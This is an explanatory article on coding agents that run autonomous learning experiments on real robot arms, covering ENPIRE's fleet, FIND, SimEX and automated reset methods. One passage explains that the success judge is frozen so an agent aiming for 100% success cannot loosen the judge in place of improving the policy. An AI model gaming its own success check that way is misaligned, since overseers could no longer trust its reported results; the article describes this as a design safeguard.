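# Autonomous AI-Run Experiments on Physical Robots: How They Work, How Reliable They Are and How They Are Kept Safe

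## What is an autonomous experiment on a physical robot?

In an autonomous experiment on a physical robot, software runs repeated attempts at a task. It resets the scene, operates the robot, decides whether each attempt worked and changes the robot's control program before the next one. Since 2026 this software has often been a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code by itself over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples.

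*ENPIRE* (2026), by Xiao, Xie and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, gives an example in which a robot arm has to push a thin pin into a hole 4 mm across. If the arm comes down slightly off-center, the pin can catch the rim and slip out of the gripper. Before the arm can try again, someone has to notice the failure, find the pin, put it back in the gripper at a usable angle and move the arm over the hole. After enough failures, someone also has to work out the cause and change the program. Researchers and students have traditionally done all of this. Xiao and colleagues write that even the best current training methods still rely on people to collect data, reset the task, evaluate the results and adjust the algorithm.

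The *policy* is the program or trained neural network that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. A *trial*, also called an episode or a rollout, is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end. A *reset* returns the robot and the objects to a valid starting state. In the pin task, that means the gripper holds a pin in a good pose above the hole. The *success judge* is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. For the pin task, it returns 1 if the pin is fully inserted and stays in place, and 0 otherwise. The *harness* is the software around the coding agent that sets what the agent can read, call and change, and records what happened.

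The experiment runs these pieces in a loop. The reset prepares the scene, the policy runs, and the judge scores the result. The agent then reads the logs, videos and scores, guesses what went wrong, and edits the policy or the code that trains it before the next reset. "Autonomous" refers to this repetition. People still choose the task, and in ENPIRE they also help build the reset and the judge beforehand.

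### What the agent revises

A policy can come about in several ways, and the agent's edits look different in each.

Behavior cloning trains a neural network to copy demonstrations that people record, often by steering the arm remotely. Training adjusts the network until it outputs roughly the movement the demonstrator made in the same situation. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements, are first trained this way.

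In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$, where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The standard setup also assumes that every trial starts from a state drawn afresh from a fixed distribution, $p_0$. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) points out that on a real robot, this often means a person has to put everything back by hand.

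A policy written as code is an ordinary program that calls functions to find objects in the camera image, does some geometry, and calls other functions to move the arm. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents in the physical world, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress that such a program remains after the trial, so an agent can find the faulty routine, change it and compare the new version with the old. Nobody can read a neural network's weights this way. ENPIRE's agents were free to use any of these methods and to combine them.

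### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

Reports of an AI model "controlling a robot" can mean quite different things.

A model can steer the robot live, using each new camera image to choose the next movement and correct earlier errors. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this without any training for the tasks and averaged 22.48% success on 42 simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of the best trained policy in the comparison at 19.34%. Live steering adds the model's response time and cost to every trial, and it does not necessarily produce an improved policy.

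An agent can instead improve a policy inside a simulator, where no real robot has to move. For NVIDIA's GR00T 2, an agent spent about 35 days revising the algorithm that trains the robot's policy. In each round, it kept at most one candidate, and only if that candidate beat the current best by a preset margin. The best training recipe gained 10 percentage points on simulated tasks, according to Qin and colleagues.

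In an autonomous experiment on a physical robot, an AI agent improves a policy through trials on hardware. The agent can take an hour to think between trials because it does not issue the robot's movements itself. In ENPIRE, the policy issues them thirty times a second from a workstation beside the robot. The agent learns from whether the robot gets physical pins into holes.

Some systems are borderline cases because they use both simulated and physical trials. *SimEX* (2026) has an agent develop skills in simulation and then adapt them to the real robot within a few trials, using each real trial to inform many simulated tests of possible repairs. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) studies how simulated experiments and human guidance can help an agent revise a robot program when physical trials are scarce. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) instead sorts systems by what the agent produces, and puts ENPIRE among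 those where the agent trains a policy. But where the deciding trials take place matters more for reliability and safety, because a simulated arm cannot break anything and success in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot.

### Why a trial is harder than a software test

Developers built coding agents for software, which usually comes with automated tests. The agent changes a line, runs the tests, often gets results within seconds, and can undo the change with one command. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that people can trust a software agent to iterate because the tests are independent of the model that wrote the code. A physical workbench doesn't come with independent tests by default.

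Physical trials are much slower than simulated ones. Xiao and colleagues note that Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model wrote reward functions, ran thousands of simulated trials a minute. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 office robots at Google DeepMind took about seven months to collect 77,000 real trials. At 2,000 trials a minute, a simulator would pass that total in under forty minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the robots also had to drive to their tasks, but allowing for that would not change the difference much.

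Physical trials also vary, even when the agent changes nothing. Xiao and colleagues gave three coding agents Push-T, a task in which a robot slides a T-shaped block onto a target, first in a simulator and then on a real arm. All three solved it in simulation, two of them reaching 95% success within about two hours, but two of the three failed on the real arm. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction, contact and robot dynamics, which vary between trials and between robots. Because a change that helped once may have helped by luck, the agent needs a batch of trials where a software agent might need a single test run, which makes physical experiments even slower.

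Physical changes are also harder to undo than changes to software. Version control can restore a program, but it can't pick a pin up off the floor. In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, a robot learning to clean glasses might break them. Li and colleagues cite a simulated result that suggests how much the ability to undo helps. On the 391 core tasks of Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra working through Codex succeeded 28% of the time when it saw only the robot's sensors and could not reset. With unlimited resets and saved states, it succeeded 53% of the time. Two thirds of those successful runs began from a saved state, which let the agent retry a hard stage without repeating everything before it. Hardware has no saved states, so somebody has to build a machine procedure that puts the objects back, and that procedure takes time and can itself fail.

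The missing test suite may be the hardest of these problems. Someone writing a test for "put the pin in the hole" has to decide how deep the pin must go and whether it counts if the pin falls out when the gripper opens. A software agent can usually print the value of any variable, but an agent running a robot has to infer the true state of the scene from camera images and joint readings. If it infers wrongly, it tries to fix a fault that does not exist or, worse, keeps a change that did not work.

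The same doubt applies to the agent's tools. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) adapted the architecture of a coding agent to improve robot policies. The main difference affecting the design was that trained policies, training pipelines and data collection fail routinely. Yu's system therefore measures the quality of each tool, records every call, and discards the measurement when the underlying component changes. This lets the operator leave, but Yu reports that the automated loop did not choose better versions than a human in the one line of policies measured.

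### From robot scientists to coding agents

Machines have run their own physical experiments for more than twenty years. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robotic system that formed hypotheses about what particular yeast genes do and tested them by growing yeast strains that lacked those genes. Its strategy for choosing the next experiment was competitive with human performance, and cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random.

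At the end of 2005, the same group started up a successor called Adam, which needed people only to supply yeast strains and consumables. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam formed 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of those hypotheses. It also got one wrong. The growth data fitted the hypothesis, but the gene had another function, missing from Adam's model of the cell, that could explain the same data. Autonomous laboratories now work around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026).

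Those laboratories use the robot as apparatus to study yeast or batteries. In robot learning, the experiment tests the robot's own behavior, and the early obstacle was that a person had to reset it between attempts. Eysenbach and colleagues observed in 2017 that data collection was often held up because the robot had to wait for a person, rather than because collection itself was slow. They trained a second policy to return the robot to the start after the first policy's attempt. If the second policy's estimated chance of getting back fell too low, it took over before the first could act. On one pushing task this halved the number of manual resets for the same final performance, though all the robots in the study were simulated.

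AutoRT (January 2024) used language models to assign tasks to a fleet of real robots under human supervision. A vision model described what each robot saw, a language model proposed tasks involving those objects, and a further check rejected tasks that were unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. Most of the 77,000 trials ran a simple scripted picking policy, which succeeded 21% of the time. The trials were meant to gather varied data for later training, so no agent rewrote the policy between them.

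The rewriting came from software. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy called the system "autoresearch", a name that remained in use. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes the setup as one file the agent may edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each run. Critics objected that automated tuning of machine learning was years old. Karpathy replied that the older methods could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can.

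Li and colleagues list several 2026 systems in which Claude Code, Codex or similar agents work on robot programs, most of them mainly in simulation. Anthropic tested its models on a real robot dog. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to the robot. By June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had completed every task the human teams had completed, without help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team. This result shows how quickly a model can get an unfamiliar robot working, but it provides little evidence about whether a policy keeps improving over hundreds of trials.

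ENPIRE, also from June 2026, addressed that second question by running the autoresearch loop on real robot arms. Xiao and colleagues wrote that no earlier system had autonomously run and optimized a physical robotics loop under an explicit hardware budget, because the older robot scientists never wrote their own tools and the language-model research agents never worked with real robots. By September, *SimEX* treated the approach as an established line of work but noted that long sequences of trials depend on carefully engineered resets, success checks and safety monitoring.

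## How does a coding agent run the whole loop on real hardware?

ENPIRE splits the work into two stages. In the first, people and a coding agent build the safety bounds, reset and success judge that the experiment needs to run repeatedly. These then stay fixed. In the second, the agent works alone and can change only the policy and its training code.

Xiao and colleagues divide the system into four modules, whose abbreviations spell its name. The environment module (EN) contains the safety bounds, the reset and the judge. The policy improvement module (PI) launches training. The rollout module (R) runs trials on one robot or several. In the evolution module (E), agents read logs, consult research papers and rewrite the training code. By the time stage two begins, the environment and rollout modules are finished, and the agent can call them but not edit them.

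### Building an environment the agent cannot edit

The task description for pin insertion is two sentences, one on what counts as success and one on how each trial should start. The agent turns it into a Python class with a few functions. In the version Xiao and colleagues sketch on their project page, `reset` restores the scene, `get_observation` returns what the robot senses, `step` carries out one action and `get_reward` returns the score. The class follows the layout of Gym, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning that OpenAI released in 2016. Training code written for simulated Gym tasks can therefore work with the physical robot in much the same way.

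To fill in these functions, the agent combines existing tools. SAM 3 is an image model that outlines any object named in text, BundleSDF tracks an object's position and orientation, and cuRobo plans arm movements that avoid collisions. People look at the results and ask for corrections. They also record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts to test the judge, and decide how accurate and fast the judge has to be.

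Freezing the result prevents an agent told to reach 100% success from loosening the judge instead of improving the policy. It also gives every agent and training method the same test, and people have to do the setup only once for the whole fleet. *RESET* (2026), a system in which a coding agent improves robot programs in simulation, similarly makes its scorer read-only and prevents the robot program from seeing the scorer or the simulator's hidden state.

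However, freezing the judge does not correct errors it already has. If it accepts half-inserted pins, it will keep accepting them throughout stage two, while the agent searches for policies that score well.

Stage one also limits which tasks the system can take on. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, points out that people would probably still need to reset and evaluate more complicated tasks. It is feasible to write software that checks whether a pin is in a hole, but it would be much harder to write software that checks whether a kitchen has been tidied, and harder still to automate a reset that makes the kitchen untidy again in a useful way.

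### What runs at each robot

ENPIRE's fleet has eight identical stations. Each station has two YAM arms made by I2RT, and each arm has six joints and a gripper. One camera points down at the table, and each wrist has its own camera. Inserting a graphics card into a motherboard uses a fourth camera at the side. A single workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card runs the policy, the robot server and the coding agent's software.

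Between the agent and the motors there are two faster layers. The policy chooses new target positions for the joints 30 times a second. Below it, a controller adjusts the motors 100 times a second, so it makes about three adjustments for each target. For the six arm joints, Xiao and colleagues use proportional-derivative control with gravity compensation. In its textbook form, this sets the motor torque to

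$$\tau = K_p(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q} + g(q),$$

where $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the speed of the joint. The first term pulls the joint toward the target like a spring, and the second damps the movement so that the joint doesn't overshoot. The last term, $g(q)$, holds the arm up against its own weight. The gripper works differently and closes with a limited force.

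With this arrangement, the arm doesn't have to wait for the language model before each movement. *SimEX* includes a comparison with a coding agent that had to choose every movement itself in simulated barcode-scanning tasks. The agent called its language model about 30 times per trial and waited 40 minutes for the answers, more than 50 times as long as the robot spent moving. None of its 15 trials finished within the time limit.

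The ENPIRE agent operates the robot by sending commands to a small web server on the workstation. The command `/start` begins a trial on the real arms, `/home` returns them to their resting position, and `/restart` creates an empty folder for the next trial's data. Push-T, the block-sliding task, has two extra commands because the arm can hide the block from the overhead camera. `/avoid` moves the arm out of view, and `/resume` returns it to where it was. The policy sets the joint angles, not these commands.

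Each trial gets its own folder so that the agent can match results to the change it was testing. If it tried a new training loss and then a new batch size, and saved both trials in one folder, it could not tell which change had helped. The agent may still reuse old data on purpose, and with separate folders it knows where the data came from.

Reinforcement learning uses three processes: one operates the robot and records each trial, another trains the neural networks, and the third answers requests for the next action. The recorder saves the camera videos and sensor readings, and labels every step by whether the trained policy or a person steering the arm chose the action. The trainer periodically checks the disk for new trials and sorts their steps by label. It keeps human demonstrations in a separate store and mixes some of them into every training batch. Because the recorder and the trainer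 exchange only files, the agent can rewrite the trainer without changing the program that moves the arms.

### How the agent improved the pin policy

Xiao and colleagues give the agent at every station the same short prompt, with a goal of 100% success over every window of 50 consecutive trials. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting through 50 trials without a failure. They also ask the agent to assign subagents, helper agents that it starts itself, to study reinforcement learning, behavior cloning and combinations of the two. The agent may reuse trained networks and data from one hypothesis to the next, and it must keep up with what the other stations are doing.

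Before an ordinary session, the researchers delete the data, trained networks and logs from earlier sessions. The agent then runs commands without asking for approval for each one.

The work follows Karpathy's autoresearch pattern. In the pin task, one round goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent reads research papers on robot learning and looks through the videos, sensor logs and scores from recent trials.
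2. It forms a hypothesis about what is holding the policy back.
3. It edits the training code to test that hypothesis and trains a new version of the policy.
4. It runs the new policy on the robot, with the frozen reset before each trial and the frozen judge after it.
5. It compares the success rate with the previous best, keeps or drops the change, and writes a summary.

The agent does not always need to see the videos. On a simplified version of Push-T, Xiao and colleagues compared a Codex agent that could view images directly with two restricted versions, one that could not view images at all and one that could ask a separate model to describe them. The unrestricted agent succeeded first, followed by the one that could not view images. That agent could write code to extract what it needed, while repeated requests for descriptions slowed the other one down.

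The project page shows one team's work on pin insertion as a tree of 86 ideas tried over about three hours. A few of them account for most of the progress. Idea 16 mixed demonstrations into online reinforcement learning, which means learning from new trials as the robot performs them. It raised the team's average best success rate by 3.8 percentage points.

Idea 37, behavior-cloning regularization, added 10.8 points, the largest gain from any of the labeled ideas. Reinforcement learning of this kind trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward an action will lead to, and then pushes the policy toward the actions that the critic rates highly. After only a few trials, the critic's ratings can be badly wrong. Regularization adds a penalty when the policy moves too far from what a demonstrator did. A common version of the training loss is

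$$L = -Q(s, \pi(s)) + \lambda\,\lVert \pi(s) - a_{\text{demo}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$, $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $a_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrated action and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a 4 mm hole, it makes sense that staying close to movements known to work would help.

The later ideas were refinements. Changing the weight of the behavior-cloning term added 0.4 points, and cutting the batch size from 1,024 to 512 training examples added 0.9. Idea 76, controller compensation, added 1.3, presumably by correcting for the gap that can remain between the policy's target position and the position the arm reaches.

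The smaller gains may not be reliable. If eight agents each ran 50 trials, a rise of 0.4 points in their average would be fewer than two extra successes out of 400. The agents also tried the ideas in a particular order during a single run, so the gains don't show what each idea would add elsewhere. A second version of the chart on the same page includes a step labeled "Re-evaluate", which added 12.5 points, more than any of the ideas did. The label suggests that this gain came from testing existing policies again, not from changing the training code.

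It is also hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) raises this problem about purpose-built research harnesses in general. On the simplified Push-T task, Xiao and colleagues ran Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex software. Opus 4.7 took longer in Codex, even though Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the fastest combination they tried.

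### How eight agents share their work

In ENPIRE, the eight stations are connected only through Git, a version-control system that programmers use to keep a history of their code and combine changes made by different people. All the agents start from the same training code. Each one then opens its own branch, a separate line of versions that the others can read, and uploads its code, settings and results to a shared repository.

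If the agent at station 3 finds that behavior-cloning regularization helps, the agent at station 5 can read the results and either copy that one change (called cherry-picking in Git) or merge station 3's whole branch into its own. The agents choose what to adopt, mainly by looking at success rates. Nobody assigns the hypotheses, and no central program decides which ones to keep. Under the prompt's rules, agents may not upload changes directly to the common starting branch, so an agent that breaks its own code doesn't break everyone else's.

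Stations can also fail and recover independently. When another station adopts a change, it tests that change on a different pair of arms, with slightly different friction and alignment. This offers some protection against a policy that works only because of one robot's quirk.

Agents can carry what they learn over to a new task as text. After the pin experiments, Xiao and colleagues had the agents write a summary of how their training methods had developed. The researchers gave this summary to agents starting on graphics-card insertion but withheld the old data and trained networks, so any benefit had to come from the written lessons.

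More robots don't help much if they stand idle while their agents read and write. Xiao and colleagues propose two metrics to track this. Mean Robot Utilization (MRU) is the fraction of research time during which the robots are actually running experiments. For $N$ robots in a session of length $T$, it can be written as

$$\text{MRU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{t_i}{T},$$

where $t_i$ is the time that robot $i$ spends on experiments. A single robot that is active for 30 minutes of a two-hour session has an MRU of 25%.

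Mean Token Utilization (MTU) is the number of tokens the fleet consumes per minute. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine what the model costs to use. Despite its name, MTU is not a fraction and has no maximum. A high MTU can mean that the agents are testing many ideas or rereading the same logs. Xiao and colleagues therefore also report the total number of tokens needed to reach a successful policy.

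In the pin task, MRU fell as the fleet grew from one robot to eight, because the agents spent more of their time summarizing each other's branches. Token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then much faster at eight. This may be partly because the prompt requires each agent to follow all the others. If they do, four agents read 12 branches in total, counting repeats, and eight agents read 56. A fleet in which each agent followed only two or three others might avoid much of this reading, though good ideas would also spread more slowly.

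Xiao and colleagues describe stage two as running without human intervention. People do most of their work before that stage, when they choose the task, record the examples, correct the reset and the judge, and set up the stations. Xiao and colleagues also thank five people for "fleet operation" in their acknowledgments, so the laboratory was evidently not empty while the eight robots ran unattended.

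### FIND: choosing a task that fits the scene

Building a reliable reset is a large part of ENPIRE's first stage. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for a reset. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene may already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn, since putting scattered objects back can be harder than the original task. Their system, FIND, leaves the objects where they are and looks for another task to practice.

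The robot is one Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand to hang the mug on. Fang and colleagues defined eight tasks in four pairs, and the two tasks in each pair undo each other. If the robot puts a cube into the bowl, it can next practice taking the cube out. If it fails, the cube is probably still on the table, and the robot can try again or practice with the drawer instead.

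Before each trial, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, looks at the scene and identifies the tasks that are currently possible. The system then favors the tasks at which the robot has recently done badly. Each task $i$ gets a weight

$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1 - \hat{p}_i),$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is its success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum, so that the robot occasionally returns to tasks it has mastered. Dividing each weight by the total for all the possible tasks gives the probability of choosing that task. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 60% and 50% of the time, it will practice them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%.

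After the trial, the model compares pictures from before and after to judge whether the robot succeeded. The result updates the task's success rate and serves as the reward for learning. In separate tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the model used in the experiments, took about four seconds to choose a task and under three to judge the outcome. A six-hour run contained 456 trials, or one every 47 seconds on average, so these steps should have taken only a modest share of the time.

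The learning method builds on π0.5, a pretrained VLA. Fang and colleagues first train it further on demonstrations from their own robot and then freeze it. A smaller network learns to correct its movements:

$$a = \text{clip}(a_{\text{VLA}} + \alpha\,\Delta a),$$

where $\Delta a$ is the proposed correction, $\alpha$ limits its size and "clip" keeps the result within the allowed range. The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with the skill of the original VLA. A critic, which averages ten separate estimates of future reward, compares the corrected movement with the uncorrected one. The robot uses the correction only if the critic expects it to be better by a set margin. When Fang and colleagues removed either this check or the preference for weak tasks, the robot improved much less.

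In FIND, the language model chooses what to practice and judges the results, but it never rewrites the learning algorithm. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats this as an important difference. Repeated training under a fixed algorithm improves the policy, while ENPIRE can also change the algorithm and its implementation. A system like FIND could not have come up with behavior-cloning regularization, for instance. But it also can't lose hours to a bad change in the algorithm or introduce a bug into its own training code.

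People do a different set of jobs in FIND. Fang and colleagues wrote the list of tasks and the rules for when each is possible, and recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in all. During the six-hour run, someone had to rearrange the scene 30 times so practice could continue. People also judged a separate set of trials to check the reported improvement.

The design depends on tasks that reverse each other, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. It works for drawers and cubes but would not work for ENPIRE's zip-tie task, because a robot cannot undo the cut.

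### SimEX: correcting a simulator with a few real trials

*SimEX*, by Hu and colleagues at Amazon, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon, keeps the coding agent but moves most of the experiments off the robot. The agent builds a rough simulator from a photo of the workspace, a written description of the objects, a library of 3D shapes and an empty model of the robot station.

It then develops a toolbox of two files. One contains Python functions for finding objects and moving the arms. The other documents how to use these functions and where they fail. For each task, a language model reads both files and writes a program that controls the robot. The system discards that program after the trial, so the agent can keep a lesson only by adding it to the toolbox.

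Most of the development takes place in simulation. The agent invents tasks that expose weaknesses in the toolbox, picks one weakness and works on it with about ten practice tasks. It also repeats some tasks it solved earlier to check that a new fix hasn't broken an old skill. Four copies of this process run in parallel, for 20 rounds each. Each copy can read a short description of another's experiments and reimplement an idea, but it isn't allowed to reuse the code. ENPIRE's agents freely copy each other's changes, which spreads a good solution quickly but makes the stations more alike. The rule against reusing code in *SimEX* leads to some duplicated work but more variety.

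The real robot moves only after that. It runs five trials per task, which take about ten minutes in total. After each trial, the harness runs the same program in the simulator. If, for example, the real towel slipped from the gripper but the simulated one did not, the simulator is missing something that affects the outcome. The agent adjusts the simulator until the replay shows the relevant behavior.

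The agent next writes several possible explanations for what went wrong and builds four candidate repairs. The harness tests the repairs in the corrected simulator, both on a replay of the failed trial and on five new scenes. The agent then looks at the videos and scores, decides how far to trust the simulation, and uses its own judgment rather than a fixed rule to choose a repair for the next real trial or keep the existing toolbox.

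Hu and colleagues tested the value of these steps mainly in simulation, using a different simulator in place of the real robot. On barcode scanning, the full system succeeded 85% of the time. When the agent repaired the toolbox directly after each trial, without the simulated tests, success fell to 58%. When it skipped the open-ended practice and worked toward a fixed target instead, success fell to 24%. Both parts seem to matter, and the earlier practice seems to matter more.

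On the real robot, *SimEX* succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 for Hu and colleagues' version of ENPIRE's loop. But they allowed that version only five practice trials per task, and ENPIRE depends on running many more. The comparison is good evidence for using a simulator when robot time is scarce, but we can infer little from it about which design would do better with a fleet of robots and several hours to use them.

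The ten minutes also cover only the robot's time. For the barcode tasks, the agent spent an average of 5.4 hours thinking in each of the four parallel copies, and another 31 minutes during the real trials. That is still an attractive trade for a laboratory with one robot, because thinking adds no wear to the hardware.

People supply the starting materials and the robot's basic commands, start and monitor the arms, and put the objects back by hand between trials. Resetting by hand takes little work with five trials per task, but it would occupy someone full time in ENPIRE, where the agents request 50 trials in a row.

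## How is the scene put back after each trial?

Putting a pin back in the gripper rarely takes long, but someone has to stay to do it after every trial. In *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), resetting four tabletop tasks by hand took 53 seconds per trial, or 88 minutes of an operator's time for 100 trials. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) notes that comparing the VLA OpenVLA with rival policies took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work to reset the scenes, run the policies and score the results.

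Leaving out the reset doesn't work, even when nothing can break. Eysenbach and colleagues simulated a robot that had to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets, the robot caught the ball once and then collected reward by keeping it in the cup, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below.

### A program that puts things back

For some tasks, a fixed script is enough to reset the scene. A drawer runs on rails, so a robot can close it with much the same push wherever it stopped. Zhou and colleagues use scripts for their drawer tasks. Other laboratories have built springs or similar devices into the apparatus to do this. A fixed script stops working when an object can end up anywhere on the table.

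ENPIRE's coding agent writes more flexible reset programs, which use camera data to assess the scene before they act. The reset for graphics-card insertion has to remove the card from the motherboard and prepare it for another attempt. The program first outlines the board and the target slot with SAM 3, and a depth camera adds the distance to each outlined point. The program locates the card in three dimensions by using RANSAC to fit a box to the card's points. RANSAC tries many fits on small random samples and keeps the one that agrees with the most points, so a few stray points don't distort the box.

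The gripper closes on the card, and the program checks the torque at the gripper's motor. Xiao and colleagues use torque as a substitute for touch, since it can reveal a slipping card that looks secure on camera. Once the grip is good, the arm pulls the card out of the slot. The robot passes the card from one arm to the other, along a path that the motion planner cuRobo has checked for collisions, and brings it to a parking pose for the next trial.

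The program also checks for failures during the reset and retries when it finds one. If the policy breaks a safety limit during a trial, the trial ends immediately and counts as a failure, and the same reset runs.

### A policy that undoes the task

A reset program is harder to write when the object is a cloth or when the task depends on constant contact. A robot can instead learn to undo the task. Eysenbach and colleagues trained such a reset policy in simulation, and their system triggered a manual reset only after the policy had failed a set number of times. On a pushing task, allowing four attempts instead of one cut manual resets by a factor of 2.5, but reward fell by up to a quarter.

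In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to a real Franka arm with a system called MEDAL++. They recorded 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it. The tasks were picking up a cube, hanging a cloth on a hook, covering a bowl with a cloth and inserting a soft peg. One policy practiced the task for a fixed number of steps, then another practiced undoing it, and the two alternated for 10 to 30 hours.

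The undoing policy earned reward for reaching any state like those a demonstrator had passed through on the way to the goal, so the next attempt could begin partway through the task or at an unfamiliar position. To give the robot varied experience, people reset the scene often during the first half hour. After that, they reset it about once an hour. Sharma and colleagues note that the robot could get stuck in one state even when escape was physically possible.

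AutoEval uses learned resets to test policies rather than improve them. For each scene, Zhou and colleagues record 50 to 100 demonstrations of putting the objects back from where both successful and failed trials leave them, then train an existing VLA to copy these demonstrations. They use the resulting reset policy only if it works more than 95% of the time.

In a 24-hour test, AutoEval ran about 850 trials of opening and closing a drawer with a WidowX arm, which costs less than $3,500, and needed three human interventions. The system messages an on-call person when about three resets in a row fail or when restarting the motors doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues describe the interventions only in general terms. The operator had to check and reposition the objects. If a motor had failed and the arm had collapsed onto the table, the operator also had to move the arm back.

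Retries probably explain much of this result. If each reset attempt worked 95% of the time, about 42 of the 850 resets would fail without retries. But if failures were independent, three attempts in a row would fail only once in 8,000 resets. The resets that still need a person are therefore probably those where trying again doesn't help, such as when an arm has collapsed.

Each intervention took about a minute of work, but the robot may have to wait much longer for someone to arrive. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a day with three interventions gives about 19 hours of useful robot time, assuming a response time of 30 minutes by day and eight hours at night. They estimate that a person would need about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand.

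### Resetting a task with several steps

A task with several steps can go wrong in many more ways than opening or closing a drawer. For example, a robot that has to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close the drawer might fail with the lemon still on its plate, on the table or in the open drawer. Each case needs a different reset, and a single reset policy would need demonstrations of them all.

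Jiang and colleagues' system, HALTER, splits the reset into small skills, such as closing the drawer or moving the lemon from the table back to the plate. They trained six skills for a drawer scene and six for a toy-kitchen scene, using 30 to 50 demonstrations for each. A language model chooses which skills to run and in what order. If the lemon is in the open drawer, for instance, the robot can put it back on the plate and then close the drawer.

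To plan the reset, the language model needs the position of every object, but a camera can't see a lemon inside a closed drawer. HALTER therefore records the objects' positions and the relations between them every two seconds during the trial. If the lemon disappears from view, HALTER keeps the lemon's last known position. After each reset skill, it checks that the skill had the expected effect, and at the end it checks the whole scene. If either check fails, it calls a person.

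Over 100 trials of four tasks on a Franka arm, HALTER needed 25 interventions, compared with 100 for manual resetting. Jiang and colleagues don't break down the interventions by cause, but HALTER failed to restore the scene 24 times, and 13 of those failures came from one task, putting away a stock pot and the objects used with it. On that task, a conventional motion planner restored the scene 72% of the time, while the learned skills did so 48% of the time. A mixture of learned and programmed skills might therefore do better than either alone.

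HALTER's final judgment of the reset was also wrong in nine of the 100 trials. If every intervention followed a rejected reset, the figures imply that five interventions were unnecessary and that HALTER failed to detect four bad resets.

The small skills were most useful when the task changed. On three new tasks with the same objects, HALTER restored the scene 75% of the time without new demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues' version of AutoEval, which had learned each task's reset as a whole, did so 1% of the time.

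### Chaining tasks together

FIND avoids most resets by choosing a new task that suits the scene the previous task left. It still needed 30 interventions in 456 trials. Fang and colleagues traced 21 to an object that had fallen into an awkward pose, such as a mug at an unusual angle. In seven, objects had become hard to separate, and in two, an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

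The time between interventions gives a better idea of whether the operator can leave than the number of interventions does.

| System | Robot and tasks | Interventions | Average time between them | What led to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEval | WidowX, opening and closing a drawer | 3 in about 850 trials | 8 hours | Misplaced objects or failed motors |
| MEDAL++ | Franka, four tasks with a cube, cloths and a peg | Roughly hourly | About 1 hour | Robot stuck, or too little variety in its practice |
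| FIND | Franka, eight reversible tasks | 30 in 456 trials | 12 minutes | Awkward poses, objects stuck together or out of reach |
| HALTER | Franka, four tasks with several steps | 25 in 100 trials | 8 minutes | Failed check during or after the reset |
| AutoEval's method on HALTER's tasks | Franka, the same four tasks | 46 in 100 trials | 4 minutes | Failed check after the reset |

AutoEval's approach needed help about once in 280 trials with a drawer, but in almost half the trials on Jiang and colleagues' tasks. The need for help varies far more between tasks than between methods on the same tasks, so a low intervention count may mostly reflect an easy scene. Zhou and colleagues also prepared their scenes well, for example by taping the drawer to the table and covering a toy sink with plastic wrap so that the gripper wouldn't jam.

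HALTER also lengthens each trial from 53 seconds to 121. A hundred trials would take over three hours, with a call for help every eight minutes on average. HALTER saves the operator most of the work, but it would be hard for the operator to leave during the trials.

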